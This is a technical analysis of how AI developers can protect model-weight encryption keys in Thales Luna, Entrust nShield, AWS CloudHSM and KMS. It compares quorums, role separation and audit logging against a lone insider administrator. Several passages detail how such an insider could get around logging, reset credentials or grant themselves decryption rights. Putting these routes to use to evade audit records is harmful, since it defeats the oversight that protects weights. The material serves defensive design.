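Suppose a small AI company buys a level 3 HSM that offers more than the standard requires. The device has separate accounts for the crypto officer, the key user and the auditor, and needs two of three smartcards to activate the weight key. The company has one infrastructure engineer, Ruth. She sets up the device, chooses the passwords for all three accounts and keeps the cards in her desk.

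Ruth has broken no rule in FIPS 140-3. The HSM authenticates each account individually and requires two cards to activate the key, as designed. If she then decrypts the data key and copies the weights, her use of the HSM would not count as a compromise under the standard. Clause 3.19 of the 2025 edition defines a compromise as unauthorised disclosure, modification, substitution or use of a secret parameter, and the company authorised Ruth to use the key.

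The certificate does not answer any of the four questions about a lone administrator. It is most relevant to the first, whether one person can release the key, because it establishes that an operator must log in to an individual account and that the case resists tampering. These protections keep out a burglar who steals the HSM without any credentials. The certificate does not establish how many people must take part, and at Ruth's company one is enough. The security policy may describe how the auditor's account limits changes to the log, which is relevant to the second question, but Ruth has that account too. The third question concerns creating a second identity, which Ruth has no need to do because the company gave her three. The fourth, whether a record reaches someone else in time, depends on equipment and staff outside the module.

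The company could limit Ruth's control without replacing the HSM. Ruth could keep one card and give the other two to colleagues, one of whom would also take over the auditor's account and set a new password. The HSM could send a copy of its log to a machine that Ruth does not run. These changes would work only if Ruth, as crypto officer, could not issue herself new cards or reset the auditor's password. FIPS 140-3 leaves it to the HSM's maker to decide whether a crypto officer can do either.

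## Thales Luna and Entrust nShield: two ways to keep the HSM log from its administrator

The French company Thales and the American company Entrust sell competing lines of HSMs, called Luna and nShield. Both can log events inside the device and protect that log from the administrator, which is more than FIPS 140-3 requires of a hardware module. On Luna, an auditor controls the log through a separate account. When a company first sets up its keys on nShield, it decides whether to log events, and an administrator who later wants to stop the logging has to take the HSM out of service.

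### Who can do what on a Luna HSM

A Luna HSM stores keys in separate partitions, each with its own administrator and users. Thales' *Best Practices*, a guide for the Luna Network HSM, describes the four roles that run the device and use its keys. Thales' *Audit Logging*, for the USB model, describes another role, the auditor.

| Role | Power over keys | Power over other roles | Power over the log |
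|---|---|---|---|
| HSM security officer | Can delete a partition, but can't see or use its keys | Creates partitions and sets policies for the whole HSM | None once an auditor exists |
| Partition security officer | Can't see or use keys | Creates the Crypto Officer, and can reset that role's credential if a policy allows it | None once an auditor exists |
| Crypto Officer | Creates, uses, backs up and deletes keys | Creates the Crypto User and can reset its credential | None |
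| Crypto User (optional) | Uses existing keys | None | None |
| Auditor (off by default) | None | None | Chooses what the HSM logs, checks the log and clears it |

Only the Crypto Officer and the Crypto User can decrypt a data key, so anyone who wants the model weights has to log in as one of them. The Crypto User is the better choice for a program that starts an AI model, because someone who takes over the program can't use that account to create or delete secret keys. The Crypto Officer can also set a limit on how many times a key may be used, which the Crypto User can't raise.

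The HSM separates the roles but doesn't check that different people hold them. According to Thales, a customer that doesn't need the separation can let one person control the credentials for every role. Buying more HSMs doesn't change this. If a company groups several Luna HSMs so that one can take over when another fails, the grouped partitions must share a Crypto Officer password.

### The auditor and the full log

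Until someone creates the auditor, a Luna HSM logs only a few critical events, such as tampering, erasure of the device and the creation of a security officer. It does not log decryption, so a company that never creates the auditor will have no entry in the HSM's log when someone decrypts the key to its weights.

Creating the auditor doesn't require the security officer's presence or cooperation. Thales recommends creating the auditor first, so that the log covers the security officer's set-up work. This also lets the auditor choose a password that the administrator has never seen. But if the company delays this step, an administrator with access to the host computer could probably create the auditor and keep the password.

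Once the auditor exists, nobody else can configure the logging. The auditor chooses from categories such as logins, key creation and the use of symmetric keys, which covers encryption and decryption. Logging symmetric key use is optional, but it is essential for a weight key. Thales warns that logging most events may slow the HSM, and suggests recording only the first use of a key that handles a high volume of requests. That setting would be a mistake for a weight key, because a server's legitimate request would normally come first and a thief's later request would not be logged. A weight key is used roughly once each time a server starts, so logging every use should barely slow the HSM.

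Each entry records the time, the operation, its result and who requested it. Thales's sample entry identifies the requester by a session and an application number, so a reviewer can tell employees apart only if they use separate credentials. Only the auditor can set the HSM's clock, which helps the reviewer compare the log with storage records.

The HSM sends its log entries to a host computer's disk, where the auditor can read them. Luna computes a keyed checksum over each record and the previous checksum, and nShield signs its records in batches, so a later check can expose changes in either log. But neither method can restore a deleted file. If the administrator also runs the host and deletes log files, the auditor may learn that entries are missing but not what they contained.

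If the host's disk becomes unreachable, log entries accumulate in the HSM's memory. When that memory is full, the HSM stops nearly all operations until the auditor clears the log. Thales' *Audit Logging* for the Luna Network HSM describes this behaviour. An administrator who disconnects the log's disk therefore causes an outage rather than gaining unlogged access to the key.

The drawback is that a neglected log can make the weight key unavailable, and a server that restarts during that time can't load its model. A company therefore needs a backup auditor. If the backup is the administrator, one person controls both the key and the log whenever the auditor is away.

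A factory reset removes the auditor and the logging settings, but an ordinary reinitialisation or a tamper alarm does not. After a factory reset, the company would have to restore the weight key from a backup, and the HSM would again log only critical events until someone created a new auditor. The reset is hard to hide because it interrupts service and leaves the auditor without an account. The company can limit the danger by having the auditor set up logging again before anyone restores a key.

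### Resetting the Crypto Officer's credential

Luna locks out the Crypto Officer after ten failed logins in a row. If HSM policy 15 ("SO can reset partition PIN") is on, the partition security officer can then unlock the role and set a new credential. A dishonest security officer could use that credential to log in as the Crypto Officer and decrypt the weights, even though the security officer's own role has no access to keys.

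The policy is off by default. While it is off, a lockout is permanent and the keys in the partition are no longer accessible. The partition security officer has to reinitialise the partition and the Crypto Officer role, and the new Crypto Officer then restores the keys from a backup. The default protects the keys from the security officer but makes the outage longer. A company that has had one such outage may well be tempted to turn the policy on.

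The HSM security officer sets this policy and the partition security officer performs the reset, so one employee can do both only by holding both credentials. In that case, the protection depends on whether changing the policy erases existing keys. Thales calls a policy "destructive" if changing it erases the partitions or the whole HSM. A buyer should find out whether turning on policy 15 is destructive. If it isn't, an employee with both credentials could turn it on and reach a key already in use.

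A reset can be detected because the real Crypto Officer's credential stops working, and an auditor who has chosen to log access attempts and HSM management will have a record to examine. But someone still has to treat the failed login as a possible theft rather than a forgotten password.

### Splitting a secret among several people

Both products can divide a secret into parts so that logging in or unlocking a key takes several people. The two-component split that FIPS 140-3 allows for imported keys needs both parts every time, so losing either part loses the secret. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes a more flexible scheme, which divides a secret into $N$ parts so that any $M$ of them rebuild it, while $M-1$ parts reveal nothing about it.

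The idea is that two points determine a straight line and one point doesn't. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. The device picks a random slope, here 3, and draws a line that has the secret as its value at $x = 0$:

$$f(x) = 7 + 3x \pmod{11}$$

It gives each person one point on the line and then erases the secret and the slope:

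$$f(1) = 10, \qquad f(2) = 13 - 11 = 2, \qquad f(3) = 16 - 11 = 5$$

Suppose the first and third people meet. The value goes from 10 to 5 between their points, a change of $-5$, or 6 modulo 11. Their points are two steps apart, so each step adds 3. One step back from the first point gives the secret, $10 - 3 = 7$.

The first person knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10 modulo 11. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9; and so on. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so the point doesn't help the first person guess the secret. A real system replaces 11 with a number so large that guessing the secret is impractical. For a quorum of three, it uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

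Neither vendor's description of its quorum names the algorithm, so the devices may do the arithmetic differently. Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)* explains the procedure on a Luna HSM. When someone creates a role, the HSM can write the role's whole secret to one physical key (a small USB device) or split it among up to 16 keys. To log in, the holders present their keys one after another to a hand-held reader. The HSM checks that each part belongs to the right secret and that nobody has presented the same part twice.

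Under these checks, two different keys count as two approvals even if the same employee inserts both. Each holder can protect their key with a personal PIN, which makes a borrowed key less useful.

A company has to choose this feature when it buys the HSM. According to Thales' *Multifactor Quorum Authentication*, the factory sets each device to use either passwords or physical keys, and dual control is not available on the password models. On the physical-key models, a company can give each role its own quorum or none. Thales advises against a quorum of one, which adds no security, and against requiring every key, since one absent keyholder would then block the login.

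Spare keys can undermine a quorum. Thales recommends duplicating every key and keeping some copies in a safe on the premises and others off site. A full duplicate set is enough to form a quorum, so one person with access to the safe could use it alone. For the highest security, Thales therefore advises requiring at least two people to open the safe.

The quorum also doesn't have to approve each use of the key. Once the holders have logged in, a company can leave the partition activated, and programs can use its keys by presenting a text credential. Activation lasts until the HSM restarts or loses power, though an optional setting preserves it through an interruption of up to two hours. While the partition is active, someone who steals a program's credential and can reach the HSM can use the keys without the quorum, just as DigiNotar's intruder didn't need a smartcard while a key was active.

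### nShield's two sets of cards

Entrust's *nShield Security World v13.9.3 Management Guide* (2025) describes a different arrangement. A Security World is a group of HSMs, smartcards and encrypted key files. The key files are on ordinary disks, and only an HSM in the same World can decrypt them.

The Administrator Card Set authorises changes to the World, such as adding an HSM or replacing lost cards. An Operator Card Set protects particular keys, and a World can have any number of these sets. Each card in an Operator Card Set stores a fragment of a key that the HSM needs to open the weight key, and the HSM can rebuild that key only after reading enough cards. On Luna, by contrast, a quorum rebuilds the credential for a role.

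The company chooses how many cards an action needs, and can choose just one. The Administrator Card Set must have a quorum of at least two only in a stricter mode, built to meet the international Common Criteria security standard. Entrust recommends a quorum of more than half the cards, such as three of five. Whoever holds three cards then knows that the other two can't form a second quorum.

A weight key may also be "module-protected", which means it needs no card or passphrase. Any copy of the right application can use it on a server with an HSM from the same World. Entrust suggests this for web servers that must recover immediately after a restart. An AI developer serving customers around the clock has the same need, but a thief on the server would then not need an operator card to decrypt the weights.

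If the developer uses operator cards, it must choose what happens when someone removes them. With an ordinary card set, the HSM removes the key from memory as soon as the last required card leaves the reader. With a "persistent" set, the key stays loaded after the card is removed, until the application disconnects or a time limit expires. The developer makes this choice when it creates the set and can't change it later. The ordinary kind is safer, as long as nobody leaves the card in the reader for convenience.

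By default, a quorum of administrator cards can also move a key from one Operator Card Set to a new one, so that a company can recover from lost cards. An employee with enough administrator cards could therefore move the weight key to new operator cards and use it without the original cardholders. Luna's credential reset is similar, but it is off by default.

A company can turn off this kind of recovery only when it creates the World, or for a single key when it generates that key. If it does so and then loses too many operator cards, it can never use the key again. Leaving recovery on is reasonable if several people hold the administrator cards and no one person can collect a quorum. If the company keeps all the administrator cards in one safe and the HSM's administrator has the combination, that administrator can collect a quorum alone.

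Someone can use a backup to copy keys to another HSM whose log nobody is collecting. This requires the Crypto Officer's key and a separate key for the backup domain on Luna, or a quorum of administrator cards and a copy of the Security World's files on nShield.

### Logging for the lifetime of a Security World

A company can turn on nShield's audit logging only when it creates a Security World. Entrust's *Audit Logging* explains that the setting then lasts for the lifetime of the World and applies to every HSM that joins it. A company that leaves logging off has to create a new World to add it later.

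Audit logging has been on by default only since version 13.9 of the Security World software. Before that, whoever created the World had to request it, so an older installation may have no audit log of this kind. A World with audit logging also can't use HSM Pool Mode with Entrust's support. Pool Mode lets applications treat several HSMs as one and continue when one fails, so a developer with many servers may want it. The engineer who chooses between Pool Mode and the log could be the administrator whose actions the log is meant to record.

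Even with audit logging on, nShield doesn't record decryption by default. It always records smartcard reads, card set creation and other administrative actions, but it records the use of a key only if that key has the LogKeyUsage flag. A thief can use an unflagged, module-protected weight key to decrypt a data key without presenting a card or leaving a log entry for the decryption.

The flag is usually set when the key is generated, and it becomes part of the key's access control list, nShield's version of a key policy. Entrust's *Audit* recommends the flag for valuable keys that are rarely used, such as a certificate authority's root keys, and a weight key fits that description.

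When the weight key has the flag and is protected by operator cards, an investigator can trace a decryption to the cards used. In an example from Entrust's *Audit Logging* for firmware older than version 13.5, the entry for the operation identifies the key, an earlier entry shows which card set unlocked it, and entries before that identify the individual cards. If the company keeps a register of who holds each card, the investigator can then identify the cardholders, although a thief may have borrowed a card.

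### What it costs to turn nShield's logging off

One employee acting alone can disable audit logging on an nShield HSM. The documented way is to reinitialise the HSM, which erases it from the Security World. For a model installed in a computer or connected by USB, this takes top-level rights on that computer and a restart of the HSM in a special mode, but no administrator cards. On a network model, the command is in the front-panel menu.

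However, the employee doesn't gain unlogged use of the weight key. Erasing the HSM deletes the secrets that unlock the World's keys, so the HSM can no longer decrypt the weights. Reloading the World requires a quorum of administrator cards and the World's files, and it turns logging back on. But the logging setting belongs to the World, not the key, and Entrust has a procedure for moving existing keys into a new World. A company should therefore have a second person confirm that the new World has logging enabled before any key moves.

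Reinitialising the HSM leaves a trace. It always logs the command, then destroys the key it used to sign the log and creates another, which gives the next log a new identifier. When a reviewer queries the collected records, the software marks the old log as finalised. Entrust warns that entries not exported before the erasure may be unrecoverable, so the trace is dependable only if another machine collects the log continuously.

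That collection is off by default. Entrust's *nShield Audit Log Service* describes the program that fetches entries from HSMs with newer firmware. The program's list of HSMs starts empty because two machines fetching from the same HSM would each get only part of the log, so someone has to name the HSMs on exactly one machine. If nobody collects the entries, the HSM may run out of space and refuse "certain commands", a more limited stoppage than Luna's.

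The choice of machine for collecting the log matters as much as the setting. On Linux, the group that can create a Security World can also read and change the collected log by default. The installer can restrict access to a different group, and the company can store the log on a network drive. Neither step helps much if the HSM's administrator has root access on the collecting machine, so a different person should run that machine.

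Deleting entries leaves gaps in their numbering, which appear when someone queries the log. A sudden power loss can also destroy some entries and leave a gap. Entrust lists power cycles, access outside working hours and unusual configuration changes among the events that may be cause for concern. On firmware before 13.5, the HSM also sends a signed message every 15 minutes to show that it is still active. A monitoring system could raise an alarm when a message doesn't arrive, which might have exposed the hours-long gaps in DigiNotar's logs as they happened.

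Entrust advises that the auditor be independent of the HSM's administrator, but leaves customers to ensure this through their own procedures. A Luna HSM prevents a security officer from changing the auditor's settings. nShield customers have to achieve the same separation through accounts on the machine that stores the log.

### Putting the four questions to both products

The table compares the defaults (version 13.9 for nShield) with the best arrangement for a weight key. The best arrangement assumes that different people hold the credentials and that no one person can reach a quorum of keys or cards, including the spares.

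| Question | Luna as shipped | Luna at its best | nShield as shipped | nShield at its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can one person release the key? | Yes, the Crypto Officer or Crypto User | No, unless the partition is active and the person has a program's credential | Yes, unless the company chose operator cards with a quorum above one | No, if the key needs two operator cards and nobody leaves one in the reader |
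| Can that person suppress the record? | There is nothing to suppress, because the HSM doesn't log decryption | No. Only the auditor can change the logging, and the auditor can't use keys | There is nothing to suppress, because the HSM doesn't log decryption | Not while the HSM stays in the World |
| Can that person create or reset a second identity to supply a missing approval? | No approval is missing | No, with policy 15 off | Yes, with a quorum of administrator cards | No, with card replacement off |
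| Does the attempt leave a record beyond that person's reach that someone reads in time? | No | Yes, if someone else runs the host and receives alerts | No, because no machine collects the log | Yes, on the same conditions |

With the default settings on either product, one key user could therefore decrypt the weights without the HSM's own log showing it. Storage records might still reveal the copying.

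The better choice depends partly on how many people a company can trust with the work. Ruth, the engineer who holds every login at her small company, could log in to a Luna HSM as the auditor and stop it logging symmetric key use. On an nShield HSM with the flag set on the weight key, she couldn't switch logging off inside the existing World. She also holds every card, so she might still be able to move the key into a new World that has logging off, but that takes more work than changing a setting. If she reinitialised the company's only HSM to do it, the old log would record the command. She could delete the collected log if she also ran the machine that stores it, but a company director or an outside firm could receive the log instead. For a company with more staff, Luna has the advantage of enforcing the separation between the auditor and the administrators in the HSM itself.

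Neither product's quorum does much to protect a model that serves customers continuously, because the developer will probably use an active partition on Luna or a module-protected key on nShield. The defence then depends on someone reading the log quickly.

nShield's Common Criteria mode offers a partial remedy. According to Entrust, it can limit how many times or for how long certain keys work after each authorisation, up to a maximum of 9,999 uses. The mode supports a standard written for trust services, a field that includes electronic signatures, so a developer would first have to check that the limits also suit a key that decrypts data keys. If they do, a limit of 20 uses would bring the approvers back after about 20 server starts. If the key ran out after only 15, they would know that something else had used it five times.

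## AWS CloudHSM: which operations a quorum covers

AWS CloudHSM rents HSMs by the hour. Each HSM serves a single customer, who can group up to 28 of them into a cluster. AWS maintains the hardware and says it has no access to the keys. On CloudHSM, each quorum member signs a request for an operation and the HSM checks that there are enough signatures, whereas a quorum on Luna or nShield rebuilds a secret from its parts. A CloudHSM quorum can cover only certain operations, and AWS's list of them does not include ordinary decryption, the simplest way to release a weight key.

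CloudHSM has its own user accounts. They are separate from Identity and Access Management (IAM), the permission system for most other AWS services. As AWS explains, an IAM permission can let an employee create an HSM but not log in to it. Three types of user matter here:

- An admin creates accounts and resets passwords but can't manage keys. AWS's older command-line tool calls this role "crypto officer", which on Luna means a key user.
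- A crypto user creates keys and uses them, and is therefore a key user.
- The appliance user is AWS's own restricted account, which monitors the HSM, makes encrypted backups and publishes the audit log.

According to AWS's *Change a user's password with CloudHSM CLI*, an admin can change another user's password without knowing the old one, unless that user is logged in. Without a quorum, one admin could take over a key user's account and use its keys. CloudHSM has this weakness by default, and the customer has to set up a quorum to prevent it. Luna has a similar weakness if the customer turns on policy 15.

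### Three signatures for a new account

Suppose a developer has five admins, Amara, Bram, Chen, Dalia and Emil, and wants three of them to approve every change to a user account. AWS describes the procedure for its older tool, and the newer one follows the same pattern:

1. Each admin creates a private key and a matching public key outside the HSM, then logs in and registers the public key. A file signed with the private key proves that the admin has access to it.
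2. One admin sets the quorum value to three.
3. Amara, who wants to add a key user, logs in and requests a token, a small file that identifies her and the type of operation.
4. Amara, Bram and Dalia each sign the token with their private keys, outside the HSM.
5. Amara submits the signatures, and the HSM checks them against the registered public keys.
6. Amara creates the account. The token then stops working, so another account would need new signatures.

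In AWS's example, the requester's own signature counts towards the quorum. Amara would therefore need two colleagues to sign if the quorum were three, but only one if it were two. AWS recommends having at least two more admins than the quorum value to prevent lockouts. Five admins with a quorum of three is the minimum that meets this recommendation.

In AWS's example, the token that approvers sign identifies the requester and the group of operations, but not the particular operation or the account it will affect. Once approved, it lets the requester create a user, delete a user or reset someone's password. Amara could ask Bram to approve the removal of a former employee's account and then reset a key user's password instead. To prevent this, an approver could watch while she carries out the operation. Someone else should also compare the log entry with the request. With the older tool, an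 approved token stops working when the requester logs out, so Amara can't easily save one for later.

### Decryption is not on the list

The operations that a quorum can cover fall into five groups, according to a 2025 list from AWS.

| Group | Who approves | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Admins | Creating and deleting users; changing passwords and multi-factor login |
| Quorum | Admins | Changing quorum values |
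| Cluster (one HSM type only) | Admins | Choosing which certificates the cluster trusts for connections, and enforcing their use |
| Key management | Key users | Wrapping, unwrapping, sharing and unsharing a key; changing its attributes |
| Key usage | Key users | Signing |

Wrapping encrypts one key under another so that it can leave the HSM. Unwrapping reverses this and puts the recovered key inside the HSM. Signing is the only operation listed under key usage, so a certificate authority could require approval for every signature, a control that DigiNotar's HSM lacked. AWS's *The quorum category in CloudHSM CLI* has the same five groups. AWS does not explicitly rule out a quorum for decryption, but a developer should assume that CloudHSM doesn't offer one unless a trial with a test key shows otherwise.

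If no quorum applies to ordinary decryption, one key user can have the HSM decrypt $E$ with the weight key $k$ and return the data key $d$. Adding a quorum for key management can increase the number of people able to do this. The quorum value can't exceed the number of users who own or share the key, so a developer who wants two approvers must share the key with at least one more person. According to AWS's *Reference for CloudHSM CLI commands*, anyone with whom a key is shared can use it in cryptographic operations. If $k$ permits decryption, each approver can therefore decrypt $E$ alone.

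A developer can avoid this by releasing the data key through unwrapping. The HSM unwraps $d$ and holds it internally, but the server needs $d$ outside the HSM. The key user therefore wraps $d$ under a public key $p$, for which only the server has the private key:

$$E \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{unwrap with } k\ }\; d \text{ inside the HSM} \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{wrap with } p\ }\; E'$$

The server receives $E'$ and decrypts it to obtain $d$. Both steps are on AWS's list, but the developer should rely on the first, because the data key gets its own quorum value during unwrapping, and whoever unwraps it may be able to leave that value at one. The approvers also have to check that $p$ belongs to the server, because anyone with the matching private key can read $d$.

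This works only if $k$ permits unwrapping but not decryption. Otherwise a key user could probably decrypt $E$ directly and skip the approval. Changing a key's attributes is also on the list, so the same quorum can stop a single key user from turning decryption back on.

The arrangement suits a key that staff seldom need, as did the card that CCV kept in a vault, but not one that servers use at every restart. AWS confirmed in an older reply on its customer forum that customers had to handle approval tokens through its command-line tool, though they could script the process. A program that restarts a public model will probably use ordinary decryption, so the quorum can protect the program's account but not each use of the key.

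### Setting the quorum before creating the key

A new cluster has one admin account, and whoever activates the cluster sets that account's password, according to AWS's *HSM user management with CloudHSM CLI*. That person can create all the other accounts alone, because no quorum exists yet. With the older tool, any admin, even one without a registered signing key, can set the first quorum value, according to AWS's *Using quorum authentication for crypto officers*. The value must be from two to eight and cannot exceed the number of admins.

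Later changes to the value require at least as many approvals as the current value. The users group and the quorum group each have their own value, and a developer has to set both. AWS states that the users value must never exceed the quorum value, yet in its own example the users value starts at two and the quorum value at one, and one admin raises the quorum value to two without anyone else's signature. Until that change, two people are needed to change an account but only one to change at least some of the rules. For the older tool, AWS says that nobody can lower a value below two once the quorum requirement is on, so a lone admin could perhaps weaken the rule but not remove it.

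According to the command reference, anyone who can reach the cluster can list its users and quorum values without logging in, so an auditor can confirm the settings without an HSM account.

A key user sets a key's own quorum values when generating, importing or unwrapping the key. AWS does not mention a way to change them later, so the developer should decide on them before creating the weight key.

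The developer should also set the admins' quorum before the weight key is created, so that every backup containing the key also contains the quorum. AWS backs up each cluster daily, and a customer who turns on a quorum by mistake can restore the earlier setting from a backup. If the weight key is older than the quorum, some backups contain the key without the quorum. Someone who restored one would still need the password of a user in that backup, but one admin's password might be enough. People who can restore backups should not be HSM admins.

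### Creating the missing approver

Suppose three key users share a weight key that permits unwrapping but not decryption. The developer can require two of them to approve each release, three of the five admins to approve each account change, or both.

| Quorum | Farid, a key user | Amara, an admin |
|---|---|---|
| On account changes only | Can release the key alone | Needs two other admins to take over a key user's account |
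| On the key only | Needs Greta or Hana | Can take over two key users' accounts and supply both approvals |
| On both | Needs Greta or Hana | Needs two other admins to take over an account |

Only the middle arrangement lets one person create the missing approver. Amara can't just add a new key user, because sharing the weight key with the new account requires approval. But she can reset the passwords of two existing key users. If their accounts used multi-factor login, which requires a signature as well as a password, the reset removes their signing keys from the quorum. AWS explains that turning on multi-factor login for an account also registers its key for quorum approval, so Amara could register her own keys for both accounts. A company that watches only for new accounts would miss this. It also needs a quorum on password resets, which AWS's users group includes.

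A quorum on both can still fail if one person holds several signing keys. According to AWS's *Register a user's token-sign quorum strategy using CloudHSM CLI*, registering a public key qualifies an admin as an approver. If Amara activated the cluster, created the other four admin accounts and chose their passwords, she could log in to all five accounts and register a key for each from the same laptop. The user list would then show five separate approvers.

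The company can prevent this by having each admin choose a new password, create a signing key on their own device, and register the key with the others present. The password change should come first, because changing the password of someone with multi-factor login removes that person from the quorum until they register again. If three of the five admins later change their passwords and forget to register again, only two approvers remain, which is too few for a quorum of three.

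CloudHSM uses the same key pair for multi-factor login and quorum approval. Signing happens outside the HSM, so a thief who copies Bram's private key and learns its pass phrase can approve requests in his name without logging in. With his password too, the thief could log in as him. AWS lets approvers use any tool that produces the right kind of signature, so a company could keep each private key on a smartcard, which is harder to copy than a file on a laptop.

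### A log of management commands

According to AWS's *How HSM audit logging works*, customers cannot turn off CloudHSM's audit log, and no setting stops its export to CloudWatch Logs, AWS's log storage service. This is a better default than Luna's or nShield's, but its usefulness depends on which events the log contains. AWS lists the creation and deletion of users and keys, password changes "and more", and an AWS support article shows how to search for successful and failed logins.

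AWS (2018) described these logs as covering "management commands" when it announced their delivery, and none of its examples is an ordinary decryption. Wrapping and unwrapping may well appear, since AWS classes them as key management for quorum purposes. A developer can check by decrypting, wrapping and unwrapping with a test key and then reading the log. If the log omits decryption, a thief who uses a key user's password may leave only a login record, and a thief who takes over a program that is already logged in may leave no record.

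CloudTrail records requests to create or delete a cluster, but AWS says it contains none of the HSM's own logs. One remedy is to use the cluster through AWS's key service, which can keep its keys in a customer's CloudHSM cluster. A server would then send decryption requests to the key service, and CloudTrail should log them. The record would be complete only if nobody could also decrypt by logging in to the cluster directly.

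Each HSM writes its own log, and the logs differ even within a cluster. When a key user creates a key, for example, one HSM records generating it and the others record receiving a copy, so a reviewer needs all the logs. AWS collects them and posts them to CloudWatch Logs in the customer's account, using an IAM role reserved for this. Customers with clusters created before 20 January 2018 may have to create the role themselves before any logs arrive.

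AWS's guarantee ends once it has delivered the log. CloudWatch Logs is part of the customer's account, where IAM permissions determine who can shorten the retention period or delete stored logs. An HSM admin doesn't get those permissions from that role, but an administrator of the whole AWS account normally has them. If Amara holds both jobs, she can't stop the HSM from recording a password reset, but she may be able to delete the record afterwards. Sharp changed the same kind of retention setting at Ubiquiti.

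AWS gives every log entry a sequence number, so a reviewer can see if one is missing from the middle of a log. A shortened retention period is harder to spot because it deletes the oldest entries and leaves the remaining numbers consecutive. A reviewer who records the last number read at each visit would notice if unread entries had been deleted.

It is safer to keep a second copy of the log in a system run by people with no power over the HSMs. AWS describes a small program that forwards each entry from CloudWatch Logs to Splunk, a commercial log-analysis product. The program still runs in the customer's AWS account, where an administrator could stop it, so the people who run Splunk need an alarm for when entries stop arriving. AWS also offers organisation-wide controls that limit what the administrator of a single account can do.

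Someone also has to respond to the log entries. In a 2025 monitoring guide, AWS recommends alarms for the creation and deletion of HSM users and for incorrect user names and passwords. The guide's security alarms don't include one for password resets. A developer with a weight key in CloudHSM should add one, because an admin could take over a key user's account by resetting its password.

### One admin and the four questions

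On a new cluster with no quorum, one key user can release the weight key, and one admin can do so after resetting a key user's password. The admin doesn't need a second identity to approve this, because no approval is required. Neither of them can switch off the HSM's log. If the log omits decryption, it hardly hinders the key user, but it still records the admin's password reset. The admin may be able to alter or delete that record, depending on who administers the AWS account, and the alarms affect whether anyone reads it in time.

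The best arrangement requires a quorum for changes to accounts and to quorum values, and approval for any unwrapping with the weight key. Each approver must also control their own signing key and no one else's. No single admin or key user can then release the key or create another approver to complete the quorum, so the defence no longer depends on someone reading the log within minutes.

A developer running a public model can have most of this, but not approval for each release. If someone takes over the program's server and the requests don't go through AWS's key service, the warning would have to come from storage records or an alarm on outgoing traffic.

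## AWS KMS and CloudTrail: when one administrator can change both the key policy and the log

AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), the key service from the opening example, differs from CloudHSM in relying largely on IAM, which also governs storage, servers and CloudTrail's settings. An administrator with full rights in an AWS account can therefore usually decide both who may use the weight key and what the log keeps. To separate those powers reliably, a company has to divide them among several accounts.

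### How KMS decides a request

AWS's *KMS key access and permissions* describes three ways to let someone use a key:

- The key policy, which every key has, can give permission directly.
- An IAM policy belongs to a user or a role. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily.
- A grant lets one recipient perform certain operations with one key. An administrator can issue a grant without editing any policy.

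If the caller and the key are in the same AWS account, the rule is roughly:

$$\text{allowed} = \big(K \lor (A \land I) \lor G\big) \land \lnot D$$

Here $K$ means that the key policy permits the request, and $G$ means that a grant does. $I$ means that an IAM policy permits it, and $A$ means that the key policy lets the account use IAM policies for this key. $I$ counts only if $A$ is also true. $D$ means that some policy forbids the request, which overrides any permission. A caller from another account needs permission both from the key's account and from an IAM policy in the caller's own account.

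According to AWS, even the root user, the most privileged login in every AWS account, can't use a key until one of these mechanisms permits it.

To find out who can decrypt the weights, a reviewer therefore has to read the key policy, the account's IAM policies and the list of grants. AWS adds a second key policy when a customer uses AWS Resource Access Manager to share a key with other accounts. This second policy can only allow actions, so it can't override a prohibition in the ordinary key policy.

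### The default key policy

The default policy for an ordinary encryption key created in AWS's web console has four statements, and AWS's *Default key policy* explains each one.

| Statement | Who receives the permission | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Account access | The account as a whole, including its root user | Every operation on the key, for anyone with a matching IAM policy |
| Key administrators | Users and roles chosen in the console | Changing the key policy, issuing grants, and disabling or deleting the key, but not decrypting with it |
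| Key users | Users and roles chosen in the console | Encrypting, decrypting, re-encrypting and generating data keys |
| Use through AWS services | The same key users | Letting an AWS service, such as its disk storage, use the key on their behalf |

The account-access statement makes $A$ true. AWS calls this statement critical because it keeps a key manageable if the company deletes every user that the key policy names. It also lets an administrator whose IAM policy allows every action decrypt immediately, even though the key policy doesn't name that administrator as a key user. When a program creates a key without specifying a policy, the key gets only this statement, so IAM policies alone control access to it.

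The key-administrator statement covers whole families of operations, so if AWS adds a new operation to one of those families, existing administrators automatically get permission to use it. A company can prevent this by replacing the families with a fixed list of operations.

The key-user statement permits re-encryption, a less obvious way to release a key. Re-encryption takes a data key encrypted under the weight key and encrypts it under a different KMS key, without showing it to the caller. Anyone who can decrypt with that other key can then read the data key. A developer should remove this permission if its servers don't need it, and an alarm on unexpected key use should cover re-encryption as well as decryption.

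### How a key administrator becomes a key user

Suppose Nadia is a key administrator for the weight key and no IAM policy lets her use it, so she can't decrypt anything at first. But AWS warns that key administrators can change the key policy and create grants, and so "can give themselves and others" permissions that the policy doesn't list. Nadia could add herself as a key user, or issue herself a grant, and then decrypt the data key.

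The default policy therefore separates administrators from users in name only, since Nadia can take the one extra step without anyone's approval. That step creates a log entry, so the separation has some value if other people control the log and react quickly. A company that wants stronger separation has to control policy changes and grants as strictly as decryption. AWS's sample guardrails similarly advise customers to check for separate administration and usage roles and to restrict who can replace a key's policy.

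Some administrators can gain access to the key without changing its policy. If the company uses a key's tags (labels) to decide who may use it, anyone who can change the tags can change who has access. An account administrator can give a user new IAM permissions, or change who can assume the role that the model's servers use. The root user can reset another user's password and login device, as an expert pointed out in a forum answer, *create kms key with restrictive permission*.

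A company can reduce everyday administrators' powers within a single account by reserving policy changes and grants for a break-glass role, which staff use only in emergencies. detection.fyi's *AWS KMS Key Policy Updated via PutKeyPolicy*, a copy of a detection rule, recommends this for policy changes. AWS also publishes an example key policy designed to stop IAM policies from giving access to a key, although it leaves the root user with full access.

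For the accounts that remain powerful, AWS's *Least-privilege permissions* suggests giving the password to one person and the login device to another. This is a simple form of dual control, but it covers only the login. After that, whoever is at the keyboard can do anything the account allows, so the other person should stay and watch. The arrangement also fails if a third administrator can reset both the password and the device.

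### What an administrator can leave out of the log

CloudTrail records every KMS operation by default, including decryption, policy changes and requests that only read a key's settings. If a caller in one account uses a key in another, AWS logs the use in both. It logs a refused request only in the caller's account, so the key's owner doesn't see a failed attempt from another account.

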